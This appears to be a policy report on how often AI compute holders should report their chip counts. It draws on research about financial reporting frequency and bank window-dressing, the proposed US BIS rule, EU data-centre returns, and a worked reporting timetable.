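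The damage from a leak depends on what the extra reports reveal. The SEC thinks half-yearly accounts protect a company's secrets only when the six-month total hides something useful to competitors, or when the news loses its value during the delay. Quarterly chip counts would show more precisely when a holder received a large delivery, and a rival might use that to work out when the holder planned to train a new AI system. A regulator could limit the risk by listing sites by code number in the quarterly counts and keeping their addresses in a separate file, which holders would update only when a site opened or closed.

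## How reporting frequency changes what reporters do

Reporting frequency can also change how a company does business. In 2003 the carmaker Porsche refused to publish quarterly reports because its chief executive thought they led to short-sighted decisions. Porsche lost its place in Germany's stock index of mid-sized companies because of the refusal, as Ernstberger, Link and Vogler (2011) recount in *The real business effects of quarterly reporting*.

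Many managers admit to the behavior Porsche complained about. In a survey of 401 finance executives, about 80% said they would cut spending on items such as research to meet a quarterly earnings target, and almost 40% said they would offer customers incentives to buy sooner. The survey covers only what executives said they would do, and it doesn't show that half-yearly reports would help. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Really Drives “Short-Termism”?* (2018) raises the possibility that longer gaps between reports would increase the pressure to meet targets, which could happen if each report then mattered more.

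### How quick results become attractive

Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues (2014), in *How Frequent Financial Reporting Can Cause Managerial Short‐Termism*, used a mathematical model to work out when frequent reports do harm. Their managers are loyal to shareholders and their investors are rational, so any short-termism has to come from the reporting itself. Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues (2012), in *How Frequent Financial Reporting Causes Managerial Short-Termism*, an earlier version, set up the problem like this:

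- Business conditions are either good or bad. Nobody can observe them directly, but the manager has a private hint.
- The manager can invest in a quick project, a slow project or nothing. Both projects cost the same. The slow one earns more in total, but the quick one earns more in the first period. Investing is worthwhile only if conditions are good.
- Investors see whether the company has invested and how much. They see neither the manager's hint nor which project it is.
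- Some shareholders sell after the first period and the rest after the second, before the project has finished paying. They therefore care about the share price on those two dates, and so does the manager.

Impatient shareholders cause short-termism only when investors know less than the manager. If investors knew everything the manager knew, the share price would include the slow project's later profits from the start, and the manager would choose that project even if nearly all shareholders planned to sell early.

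Without any reports, though, the company wouldn't invest at all. Investors would have to put the same price on every investment, so managers with poor hints would be as keen to invest as those with good ones. Investors would expect this and value any investment at less than it cost.

A single report after the second period solves much of the problem. Investors have no results before then, so the manager can't influence the earlier share price by choosing the quick project and always prefers the slow one. But some managers with poor hints still invest, because investors setting the early price can't tell them apart from managers with better hints.

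Adding a report after the first period exposes those bad investments sooner and deters more of them. It also gives the quick project an advantage, because investors treat high early cash flow as a sign of good conditions. The following prices are invented to show how this works for a manager with a good hint:

| Expected share price | Slow project | Quick project |
|---|---|---|
| After the first period, without a report | $100 | $100 |
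| After the first period, with a report | $105 | $115 |
| After the second period, with a report | $120 | $110 |

With two reports, if 40% of shareholders sell early, the slow project is worth an average of $114 a share to all shareholders (0.4 × $105 + 0.6 × $120) and the quick one $112. If 60% sell early, the slow project is worth $111 and the quick one $113. The manager switches to the quick project once more than half of the shareholders sell early. With only the later report, the slow project is better no matter how many shareholders sell early.

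Investors expect the manager to switch to the quick project, so they pay less for the company. But if the manager chose the slow project anyway, investors would see weak early results and mistake it for a bad investment. Paying the manager for long-term results doesn't solve this in the model, because once new investors believed in the pay contract, the current shareholders would gain by getting the manager to ignore it.

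Frequent reports are better for companies with patient shareholders, because they stop bad investments and the manager still picks the slow project. If shareholders are impatient, frequent reports are better only when avoiding bad investments saves more than the company loses by choosing quick projects.

*Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism* describes a laboratory experiment that tested this trade-off. Frequent reports made participants modestly more short-sighted but didn't reduce overinvestment. Letting participants announce non-binding investment plans did reduce overinvestment, but only when reports were infrequent.

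### What happened to investment and patents in the US

In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017) looked for the same effect in real companies. They studied US companies that the SEC or the American Stock Exchange pushed into reporting more often between 1950 and 1970, and matched each with a company that already reported quarterly and was similar in size and industry.

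After the change, capital spending fell by 1.9% of total assets relative to the matched companies. Capital spending in the wider sample averaged 8.6% of assets a year, so this is a drop of about a fifth. The drop lasted at least five years. The two groups' spending had moved in parallel for two years before the change, which makes it less likely that the companies were already cutting back.

Kraft and colleagues found that productivity and sales growth declined along with investment. That doesn't look like managers cutting waste, which should let companies produce as much as before with fewer assets. Most of the drop in investment was in industries where investments take longer to pay off, and companies didn't reduce short-lived assets such as inventories. These findings fit the model's distinction between quick and slow projects.

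Fu, Kraft and colleagues (2020), in *Financial Reporting Frequency and Corporate Innovation*, found a similar pattern in patents. Companies that had to report more often produced 1.87 fewer patents than comparable companies after the change, and other inventors cited their patents less. The researchers compared the three years before the change with the three years after. The average company in the sample filed 6.46 patents a year, so the drop is about 29% if 1.87 is a yearly average and about 10% if it is a three-year total. More than half of the yearly observations had no patents, so a fairly small number of companies must account for much of the result.

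The same study examined share prices around two announcements. When the SEC proposed quarterly reporting in September 1969, shares in companies that reported half-yearly fell by 1% over three days, while those of quarterly reporters barely moved. After President Trump called for half-yearly reports in August 2018, shares in companies with recent patents rose by 0.6%, and shares in other companies rose by 0.3%.

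The 1969 result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding, by some of the same researchers, that compulsory reporting cut the cost of equity by more than a percentage point. For a company with a steady profit, a fall in the cost of equity from 8.7% to 7.4% should raise the share price by about 18%. Investors may have expected the companies to give up valuable projects, as the model predicts, or they may have anticipated the proposal. The estimated fall in the cost of equity may also be too large.

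### Weaker effects in Europe and Singapore

Ernstberger, Link and colleagues (2017) found in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* that European companies that had to start issuing interim management statements under EU rules did more "real activities manipulation" than matched companies. This means changing operations to improve short-term results, for example by offering discounts to bring sales forward, producing more than needed to lower the cost of each unit, or cutting research.

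Ernstberger (2016) also found that the effect was larger when investors put more pressure on the share price and when the statements contained little information. The companies' operating performance rose briefly and then fell. In the 2011 draft, which compared quarterly with half-yearly reporters, the manipulation was strongest in the first quarter and weakest in the last, when managers probably cared more about the annual result.

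But two studies found no fall in investment. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal used methods similar to those of Kraft and colleagues to study the UK's introduction of the statements. Kajüter, Klassmann and Nienhaus studied Singapore, which required quarterly reports only from companies above a certain size.

| Study | Companies that reported more often | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraft and colleagues | US, 1950–70, quarterly or half-yearly accounts | 545 matched pairs, up to five years before and after | Investment down by 1.5% to 1.9% of assets |
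| Fu and colleagues | US, 1951–73, quarterly or half-yearly accounts | 499 compulsory increases, three years before and after | 1.87 fewer patents |
| Ernstberger and colleagues | EU, interim management statements | Matched companies | More manipulation of operations |
| Nallareddy and colleagues | UK, interim management statements | Matched companies | No fall in investment |
| Kajüter and colleagues | Singapore, quarterly accounts | Companies around the size threshold | No fall in investment |

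The UK result may reflect what the statements contained more than how often companies reported. According to Kraft and colleagues, 94% of the UK companies that had to start publishing the statements gave no quarterly sales or earnings figures. In the model, an early report causes short-termism because investors judge the company on an early figure, which most of these statements lacked.

Singapore's companies did publish figures, so that explanation doesn't work there. Its corporate disclosure council had recommended exempting companies worth less than 75 million Singapore dollars. Companies near such a threshold are small and may have fewer short-term investors to please. The data in the US studies are also more than 50 years old. Kraft and colleagues note that the effect could be larger today if pressure on managers has grown, but the studies of more recent reporting rules don't clearly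 support that.

The European studies measured different things, too. A company that postpones a $10 million training program from March to April improves its first-quarter profit but still spends the money that year. Researchers measuring yearly investment would see no change, but those looking for unusual operating decisions might notice the delay. Abandoning a project does more harm than delaying it, and the evidence that companies do this comes mainly from the US.

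Frequent reports can also make managers more careful. Downar, Ernstberger and Link (2018) studied companies' cash holdings, which managers can easily waste. Other researchers cite the paper as evidence that more frequent disclosure restrains managers. Fu and colleagues mention a study by Balakrishnan and Ertan in which banks that reported more often had better loans.

### Would compute holders become short-sighted?

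Having to declare chips every quarter is unlikely to make holders buy fewer of them, although the US results might suggest it would, since chips and data centers are long-lived investments. The model depends on investors using an early result to guess whether an investment was good. A chip count contains no results, only the amount a holder has invested, which investors in the model can already see.

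A holder's share price also doesn't usually depend on its declaration. If only a regulator sees the count, investors can't react to it. A listed holder in the US already publishes quarterly earnings, which will put far more pressure on its managers than a separate chip count.

Public declarations could have some effect on when holders buy chips. Investors might take a rising chip count as a sign that a company is ahead in AI, and a government might want its national total to look impressive. Either could lead a holder to buy chips before it needs them, which is the opposite of the underinvestment that researchers found in the US. A regulator can avoid most of this effect by publishing only national totals, or by publishing individual figures after a delay.

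The benefit of frequent reports in the model is more relevant to compute. A manager is less likely to make a bad investment when the next report will soon expose it. Similarly, a holder tempted to exceed an agreed limit has more reason not to if the regulator will find out in three months instead of six. But this works only if the declaration is accurate and the regulator acts on it.

### How banks shrink on reporting dates

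Banks are a closer comparison because regulators judge them partly on the size of their balance sheets, which is an amount held at a given time, like a chip count. One important measure is the leverage ratio, a bank's capital divided by its total assets and some other commitments. A bank can improve the ratio by raising capital or by shrinking, even for one day.

Repo borrowing makes it easy for a bank to look less leveraged on the reporting date. In a repo, a bank sells a security for cash and agrees to buy it back, often the next day. A bank with $30 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 3%. If $100 billion of its repos expire on the last day of the quarter and it repays them with cash, its assets fall to $900 billion and its ratio rises to 3.33%. It can borrow the money again the next day.

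In *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015), a working paper for the US Office of Financial Research, Benjamin Munyan found that non-US banks withdrew an average of about $170 billion from one of the main US repo markets at the end of each quarter, roughly 10% of that market. Many of these banks calculated their leverage ratios from quarter-end figures. US banks, which had to average their assets over every day of the quarter, had much less reason to withdraw.

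Averaging works because one unusual day hardly changes the average. If the bank in the example has $1,000 billion of assets for 90 days and $900 billion for one, its average is $998.9 billion and its ratio is still 3.00%. In 2019 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, decided that large banks should disclose a leverage ratio based on daily averages of repos and similar transactions, alongside the quarter-end ratio.

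Changing the reporting interval wouldn't have solved the problem of banks shrinking their balance sheets for reporting days. With half-yearly reports, banks would have had a reason to do this twice a year instead of four times, but readers would still have seen unusually small balance sheets. Monthly reports would have made shrinking more expensive, since banks would have had to do it 12 times a year, but each report would still have covered only one day, which banks knew in advance.

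### Counting chips on more than one known date

A compute holder can't shrink as quickly as a bank, because chips have to be physically moved and can't work while that happens. But it may have a stronger motive to shrink. A bank that shrinks for a day gains a slightly better ratio, whereas a holder near a legal limit could avoid a penalty or an inspection. If holders know that only the total on 30 June matters, they have a reason to lower it for that day, even if only by delaying an ordinary delivery.

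The regulator could therefore ask for the average number of chips over the quarter as well as the number on the last day. Suppose a holder has 40,000 chips for the first 86 days of a 91-day quarter and 30,000 for the last five. The number on the last day is 30,000, but the average is about 39,450. If the two figures differ widely, the regulator has reason to ask what happened, though the explanation may be innocent, such as the sale of a site.

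Averages can hide a short period with many chips, which matters if the regulator wants to know how much computing power a holder could use at once. A holder with 40,000 chips for 66 days and 100,000 for 25 days averages about 56,500. The form should therefore also include the highest total on any day in the quarter. This is less of a concern for banks, which are usually suspected of looking smaller at the end of the quarter than they normally are.

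Holders need daily records to calculate either figure. They can work out these records from the March total and the dated list of chips received and disposed of. Inspectors can repeat the calculation and check the dates against suppliers' and buyers' records.

The regulator could also add a counting date retrospectively. On 1 July, for example, it could ask every holder for its total on 14 May. Nobody could have prepared for that date, and using the same date for every holder would still prevent double counting. Holders wouldn't have to stop work for a count, since the figure would come from their records. An occasional unannounced visit would test whether those records match the hardware in the racks.

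A randomly chosen reporting date will usually show a holder's normal total despite a short dip, but it will usually miss a short peak. If the total is unusually low for the last five days of a 91-day quarter, a random date has a 95% chance of showing the normal level. If the total is unusually high for ten days, one random date has an 11% chance of falling in that period, and two dates have a 21% chance. The regulator needs the movement records to catch peaks.

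## Reporting duties already written for AI computing capacity

In 2024, the US government proposed requiring quarterly reports on large AI computing clusters, but the requirement never took effect. The EU has collected yearly reports from data centers since 2024. These mostly cover energy and water, but they are the closest direct evidence of how well data-center operators complete compulsory reports.

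### The US proposal for quarterly notices

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful AI models and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a compulsory survey to some companies in January 2024. That September, it proposed a rule that would require regular reports (Federal Register, 2024).

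A company would have to notify BIS each quarter if it was doing either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- training an AI model with more than 10^26 calculations
- acquiring or building a cluster that could do more than 10^20 calculations a second, with its machines linked at over 300 gigabits a second.

An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second at 16-bit precision, a common setting for training, so the cluster threshold was about 100,000 H100s. The chip is twice as fast at 8-bit precision, which lowers the threshold to about 50,000. BIS didn't state which precision to use, so a holder with 70,000 chips could have argued that it didn't need to report.

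Notices were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, 15 days after each quarter ended. This deadline was much shorter than Form 10-Q's, but the notice only had to identify the activity. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. If a company sent its notice on 15 April and BIS replied the same day, the answers would be due on 15 May, 45 days after the quarter ended. If they were incomplete, BIS could require a corrected version within 14 days, and it could then ask for clarifications within another seven. The full account might therefore arrive on 5 June, or later if BIS took longer to reply, since the rule set no deadlines for BIS.

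Companies also had to report their plans, because a reportable training run could start and finish between two quarterly notices. A cluster at the threshold, running at 40% of its maximum speed, needs about 29 days to do 10^26 calculations. The April notice had to include everything the company planned up to 15 October, so a run planned for September would appear in April and again in July. BIS could then compare both plans with what the company reported in October.

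Reported plans don't cover sudden decisions. If a company decided in late April to buy a cluster and took it over on 1 May, BIS would first learn of it on 15 July, 75 days later. An event notice would remove that delay.

BIS also required a company that had reported an activity to send an email in each of the next seven quarters, even if it had nothing new to report. If an email was missing, BIS would have known that something was wrong. After seven of these confirmations in a row, the company could stop until it had another activity to report.

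The proposal was less suited to counting chips. Companies would have had to notify BIS when they acquired or built a cluster, but not when they sold one. BIS's list of compulsory follow-up topics covered only how companies trained, secured and tested AI models, and who held them. The executive order had also called for the location and computing power of each cluster. BIS could have asked about these too, because its list was a minimum, but a drafter who wants a chip count should write those questions into the rule.

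BIS expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. That would be about 83 hours per company each quarter with 15 companies, or 250 hours with only five, so the estimate gives only a rough idea of the burden on each company. The SEC estimates that a single Form 10-Q takes 135 hours.

According to the Federal Register notice, BIS chose a quarterly schedule to get timely information while giving companies regular dates to plan around. It didn't compare quarterly notices with monthly or half-yearly ones, although it invited comments on the frequency and on alternatives. The debate also covered who should report. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) questioned the use of computing thresholds.

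The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. BIS hadn't adopted it when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction behind the rule, but BIS had based its authority on the Defense Production Act, an older law that lets the president require reports from industry. A later administration could probably use the same law to try again.

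### The EU's yearly returns

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centers to report on their energy use and sustainability. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details and requires operators to report on every site whose installed IT equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at most, so about 400 of these chips would reach the threshold. The requirement also covers sites with no AI chips.

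Operators had to file the first reports, for 2023, by 15 September 2024. Since then, they have had until 15 May to report on the previous calendar year. The figures are therefore normally due 135 days after the year ends, and those for 2024 were 500 days old when those for 2025 were due. A data center that opened in January 2025 didn't have to appear in the database until May 2026.

| | US proposal | EU returns |
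|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A cluster of about 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, or a very large training run | A site with 500 kW of IT equipment, equal to about 400 H100s |
| Interval | 3 months | 12 months |
| Lag | 15 days for the notice, 45 days or more for the details | 135 days |
| Plans | Next six months | None |
| Main content | New clusters and AI training | Energy, water, floor area, server and storage capacity |
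| Who sees individual reports | US government | Commission and the country where the site is |

The EU form has no field for the number or model of chips. Its closest item is server capacity, a performance score based on a standard test. EUDCA, the European data-center trade association, explains that no operator had to report this item in the first round because the requirement only covers servers installed after the regulation took effect on 6 June 2024. The score may also not reflect the performance of servers built around graphics chips, the kind most used for AI.

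Installed power would be a useful substitute, since it limits how many chips can run at once. But when it changes during the year, operators report a weighted average. A site with 10 megawatts of equipment until the end of September and 50 megawatts from 1 October would report about 20 megawatts for the year, less than half of what it has by December.

The regulation's dates are also confusing. Operators must report on the year before the "reporting year", which makes the reporting year the one in which they file. But they must give server capacity as of 31 December of the reporting year. Read literally, the rule requires a return due on 15 May to include a count taken seven months later. The Commission presumably meant the previous December. A compute regulator can avoid this mistake by printing the actual counting date on each form.

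### Who reported in the first round

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by the consultants EY with two research institutes, examined the first returns and found 770 data centers in the database, about 35% of an estimated 2,199 in the EU. That share includes nine months of late returns, because the assessment used data received up to 20 June 2025.

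The share of estimated data centers that sent returns varied widely by country: 73% in Germany, 50% in France, 44% in the Netherlands, 25% in Spain, 15% in Ireland and 7% in Sweden. The consultants had no usable returns from six countries, including Estonia, which had sent ranges instead of exact figures for three sites.

These percentages aren't compliance rates, because nobody knows how many data centers had to report. No country could supply a full list of its sites, so the consultants relied heavily on a commercial directory that data centers join voluntarily to estimate the total. Some of the sites in that estimate were probably too small to have to report. Of the 770 that reported, 608 were above 500 kilowatts. The compliance rate would be 28% if every site in the estimated total was also that large, and 55% if only half were.

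The consultants gave several reasons for the missing returns. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. Some operators had technical trouble, especially when uploading returns for many sites at once. Others had trouble getting the information because they run colocation data centers, where the operator provides the building, power and cooling and customers install their own servers. The operator may not know what those servers do, and its contracts may forbid it to share what it knows.

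More than half of the data centers that reported were colocation sites, so this problem would matter for chip reporting too. A regulator could ask the landlord for a list of tenants and the power each has reserved, in addition to the declaration from the company that runs the chips. Inspectors could then question a tenant that has reserved, say, 20 megawatts but declared nothing.

A regulator also needs a list of likely holders before the first deadline. Otherwise it can't tell a holder that ignored the rule from a site that never had to report. Power companies know which sites have large connections, and chip sellers know where they sent large orders.

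### Missing fields and implausible figures

Operators that did report filled in most of the form. The consultants counted an entry as valid if it wasn't empty or, where zero made no sense, wasn't zero:

| Item | Valid entries |
|---|---|
| Year the data center opened | 100.0% |
| Computer room floor area | 98.8% |
| Total energy use | 96.9% |
| Energy used by IT equipment | 96.3% |
| Installed IT power | 93.9% |
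| Total water use | 90.6% |
| Energy from back-up generators | 78.1% |
| Average temperature of waste heat | 73.2% |

Operators left the fewest gaps in basic facts and the most in the waste heat figure, which requires averaging temperatures across every measurement point for a year. They could omit many of the energy and water items in the first round for technical reasons, so the high reporting rates for energy use are encouraging.

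But a completed field can still be wrong. The consultants compared related figures to see whether they made sense together:

| Test | What it compares | Passed | Sites that failed | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power density | Power and floor area | 88.4% | 80 | Zero or far too low |
| Full-load hours | Yearly energy use and installed power | 68.7% | 183 | Under 50 hours or over 8,760, the number in a year |
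| Power usage effectiveness | Total energy and energy used by IT equipment | 86.1% | 94 | Missing or far too high |
| Water usage effectiveness | Water and energy used by IT equipment | 93.5% | 42 | Missing or far too high |

The European Commission's consultants judged 76.8% of the data centers reliable overall and 151 potentially unreliable. That looks generous, because 183 sites failed the full-load test. Apparently, a site could fail one test and still count as reliable.

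The consultants also checked that the number entered for each site's yearly energy use, in kilowatt-hours, was at least as large as the number for its installed power, in kilowatts. A site would pass if it ran at full power for one hour a year, but about 21 of the 756 sites tested (2.8%) failed. Most likely, someone entered a figure in the wrong unit.

Wrong units may also explain the oddly high average for installed power. The average was 17,075 kilowatts, but the median (the middle site by size) was only 1,287. Only 55 sites reported more than 10 megawatts, and they would need to average well over 150 megawatts for the overall average to be right. But the average site's IT equipment used only enough energy in the year to run at 17,075 kilowatts for 905 hours, about 38 days.

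A single unit error could produce most of that gap. If the operator of a 10-megawatt site entered its power in watts instead of kilowatts, the database would record 10 million kilowatts, and the average for 770 sites would rise by about 13,000 kilowatts. The consultants didn't trace the average to a particular entry, but they listed misread units among the likely causes of bad data.

A mistake like this matters more in a national chip total than in a study of typical data centers. Researchers can use the median, which one absurd figure barely affects, but a government needs the sum. If a holder with 8,000 chips typed 8,000,000, the total would be useless until somebody noticed the error.

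Unusual figures can also be correct. A site that has just opened may run its cooling system with very few servers, so it looks extremely wasteful. The consultants recommended checking the context before discarding a figure. They also planned automatic checks that would warn operators as they entered data. A chip reporting form could similarly prompt operators to confirm a count that is ten times the last one, or one that implies more power than the site can supply.

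### What the EU evidence suggests about frequency

Operators had to report only once a year and had more than eight months after the end of 2023 to prepare their first return, but many of the returns still contained implausible figures. The consultants' explanations suggest that unclear definitions, missing data and careless entry were more to blame than haste, so reporting less often or allowing more time wouldn't fix most of these problems.

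The yearly schedule may have made reporting problems harder to fix. The consultants presented early findings at a workshop on 31 March 2025, six weeks before the second return was due. The Commission published the full assessment in July, two months after that deadline. An operator that read it in July would not submit its next regular return until May 2026. With quarterly returns, it could have corrected its method within three months, but a quarterly form as long as the EU's would have been a much heavier burden.

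Later returns should be better, since operators and national authorities were new to the scheme in the first round, but the public evidence so far isn't reassuring. Confidentiality concerns compromised reporting in the second round, according to the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). The institute, which advises and certifies data centers, adds that the Netherlands was the first country to publish its data and the most open in doing so, which exposed persistent quality problems.

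The confidentiality concerns arose even though the regulation already protects individual returns. The public sees only totals and averages for each country and the whole EU. An average for one type or size of data center is published only if at least three sites contributed data. Data on AI chips is more sensitive than data on water use, so compute holders would probably want stronger assurances about who can see their declarations.

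### Changes to the EU scheme in 2025 and 2026

The Commission has been revising the form and planning new uses for the data. In October 2025, it published a follow-up study, *Assessment of Next Steps to Promote the Energy Performance and Sustainability*, in which Hinterholzer, Hintemann and colleagues proposed ways to improve data quality. In December, the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) sent its own recommendations on the scheme.

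In March 2026 the European Commission published a draft regulation and invited comments until 23 April. The draft would add four new definitions and change existing ones, according to the Uptime Institute. It would also create a sustainability label, which the EU database would issue automatically from the reported data, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The Commission planned to adopt the new rules in the second quarter of 2026 and then start work on minimum performance standards. In *EU label and performance value proposals move ahead* (2025), the Uptime Institute expected those standards to take until late 2027 or early 2028.

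A label gives operators a new reason to report on time and check their figures, but also a reason to make those figures look good. A compute regulator would face the same change in incentives if it first collected chip counts for information and later used them to enforce a limit. It could use the early rounds, when holders have little to gain from hiding anything, to find honest mistakes, and it could start regular inspections before the limit takes effect.

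### What company accounts reveal about chips

The largest cloud companies already publish some information about their computing capacity every quarter, in the accounts they file with the SEC. Outsiders can learn most from three items:

- **Capital spending** is what the company paid for buildings and equipment, including chips, during the period.
- **Depreciation** gives a rough idea of how much equipment the company already has.
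- **Purchase commitments** are what the company has agreed to buy later, and can give early warning of large chip orders.

Converting any of these into a chip count requires guesswork. Suppose a company reports capital spending of $20 billion for a quarter. If half of that went on AI servers and each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network, the company bought 250,000 chips. If 60% went on AI servers and each chip cost $30,000, it bought 400,000. If the figures were 40% and $50,000, it bought 160,000. The accounts fit all three estimates equally well, and the highest is two and a half times the lowest.

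Capital spending may also appear a quarter late, because a company can receive chips in March and pay for them in April. If it rents chips from another company, the cost may appear under leases or operating expenses instead.

Depreciation is even harder to interpret because it depends on how long managers expect equipment to last. For servers that cost $12 billion, the yearly charge is $3 billion over four years but $2 billion over six. A company that lengthened its estimate would report lower depreciation even if it still had all the same chips.

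Purchase commitments resemble the six-month look-ahead in the US proposal, but readers can't tell from them how many chips will arrive or where. The commitments may cover several years and combine chips with electricity, construction and software.

Accounts also leave out location almost entirely. US companies divide their long-lived assets between the US and other countries in their annual accounts, but they don't have to list each data center or the equipment in it. Privately owned companies and public bodies usually don't file with the SEC. A regulator that relied on company accounts would therefore know much less about private AI developers and government sites than about large listed firms.

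Company accounts can help inspectors check a holder's declaration. If a holder declares 10,000 new chips but reports $20 billion of capital spending, inspectors have good reason to ask what else it bought. They can also compare all holders' declared purchases with the data-center sales that chip makers such as Nvidia report each quarter. The two totals won't match exactly, because some chips are sold abroad and some sit in warehouses, but a large gap that lasts several quarters would suggest undeclared buyers.

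These checks would become less useful if listed holders switched to half-yearly accounts under the SEC's proposal. A regulator can avoid depending on the SEC's decision by asking holders to report, with each quarterly count, how many chips they bought and what they paid.

### Draft agreements that rely on inspection

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, relies more on continuous verification at declared clusters than on scheduled reports. Inspectors would still need an accurate starting count. If a site declares 50,000 chips but has 52,000, their running total will stay wrong by 2,000 even if they record every chip that enters or leaves. A full physical count once or twice a year would find the mistake and show whether any chips had entered or left unrecorded.

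## A worked reporting timetable for a compute holder

An invented company owns 200,000 AI chips: 80,000 at site A, 60,000 at site B, 40,000 at site C and 20,000 at site D, where it is still building. For simplicity, each chip is as powerful as an H100. A regulator must decide how often the company counts its chips, how soon it reports each count and how inspectors check the counts.

### How far a count falls behind

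A count goes out of date as the holder adds capacity, so the regulator first needs a growth rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025.

Newer figures are similar. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research group that tracks the growth of AI, reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI also found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If these additions keep growing at a steady rate, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate.

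Suppose capacity grows g-fold a year, the reporting interval is I days and the lag is L days. Just before a new count arrives, true capacity exceeds the last declared figure by:

gap = g^((I + L) / 365) − 1

With a quarterly count and a 45-day lag, the latest published count can be up to about 136 days old (I + L), or 0.373 years. If the holder's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the gap between declared and actual holdings can reach 41% in that time, since 2.5^0.373 is about 1.41. A holder that last declared 200,000 chips could therefore have about 282,000.

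| Interval | Average age, 45-day lag | Greatest age, 45-day lag | Largest gap, 45-day lag | Largest gap, 15-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 60 days | 75 days | 21% | 12% |
| Quarterly | 91 days | 136 days | 41% | 31% |
| Half-yearly | 136 days | 228 days | 77% | 64% |
| Yearly | 228 days | 410 days | 180% | 160% |

A count is 45 days old when it arrives and keeps aging until the next one replaces it, so its average age is the 45-day lag plus half the reporting interval. A half-yearly count is therefore as old on average as a quarterly count is just before the next one arrives.

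The regulator can also work backward from the largest gap it will accept. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes about 162 days to rise by half, so the interval and lag together must be shorter than that to keep the gap below 50%. A quarterly count with a 45-day lag meets this limit, but a half-yearly count does not, even if the holder delivers it on the counting date, because capacity grows by 58% in six months.

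Some organizations are growing faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At fourfold growth, the largest gap for a quarterly count is 68% with a 45-day lag and 50% with a 15-day lag.

All these growth rates measure computing power, which rises when chips improve as well as when holders buy more of them. According to Epoch AI, the number of TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but their combined computing power doubled. If the form asked only for the total number of chips, a holder could replace 20,000 old chips with 20,000 faster ones and report no change. The form has to ask for the number of chips of each model, so that the regulator can convert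 each count into H100 equivalents.

### When sites open in steps

Real data centers grow unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate site in Abilene, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, had no working capacity in late June 2025, about 130,000 H100 equivalents by late September, and 250,000 by late December. It was still at 250,000 in late March 2026 but had reached 510,000 by late May.

With half-yearly counts and a 45-day lag, the regulator's latest figure for Abilene would have been zero until 14 February 2026, when the site had about 250,000 H100 equivalents. With quarterly counts, the figure would have risen from zero to about 130,000 on 14 November 2025.

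Meta's Prometheus site grew even more abruptly, from 92,000 H100 equivalents in mid-October 2025 to 410,000 by mid-January. Steady growth of 2.5-fold a year would have added only 27% in that time. The formula is useful for choosing an interval for many holders, but it can badly underestimate how much a single site's compute will change between counts.

Capacity can also fall. In the same data, xAI's Colossus 1 drops from 280,000 H100 equivalents in July 2025 to 210,000 in September, then returns to 280,000 in November. Counts on 30 June and 31 December would have missed the dip. These are outside estimates, so the site's own records might show a different pattern.

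Holders also need time to install new chips before they can use them. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it took weeks, according to Epoch AI. When many chips are new, installation time makes a large difference to how many are running. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

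The invented company's quarterly count includes chips that aren't running yet, so if installation takes three months, the regulator will usually learn about new chips before anyone can use them. If installation takes three weeks, the count will often arrive after the chips are ready to use.

### What each interval costs

The next table uses the earlier example of a holder that spends 60 hours on each declaration, at the SEC's rate of $616 an hour. It leaves out the cost of setting up the records, which is the same on every schedule. The last column divides the cost of the extra counts by the number of days they cut from the greatest age.

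| Counts a year | Hours | Yearly cost | Largest gap, 15-day lag | Cost of each day removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | $37,000 | 160% | – |
| 2 | 120 | $74,000 | 64% | $200 |
| 4 | 240 | $148,000 | 31% | $810 |
| 12 | 720 | $444,000 | 12% | $4,900 |

Each increase in reporting frequency costs more than the last and reduces the age of the figures by less. Moving from quarterly to monthly counts adds $296,000 a year and cuts the maximum age of the figures by 61 days. The company could instead keep quarterly counts and spend 20 extra hours on each to deliver it in 15 days rather than 45. That would cost about $49,000 a year, or $1,600 for each of the 30 days saved.

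These sums would be small for a company whose chips cost $6 billion (at $30,000 each), but monthly reporting may be a greater burden on the regulator. With 50 holders, it would receive 200 counts a year on a quarterly schedule and 600 on a monthly one. If an analyst needs two days to check each count, the regulator would need about two full-time staff for quarterly reports (400 days of work a year) and six for monthly reports (1,200 days).

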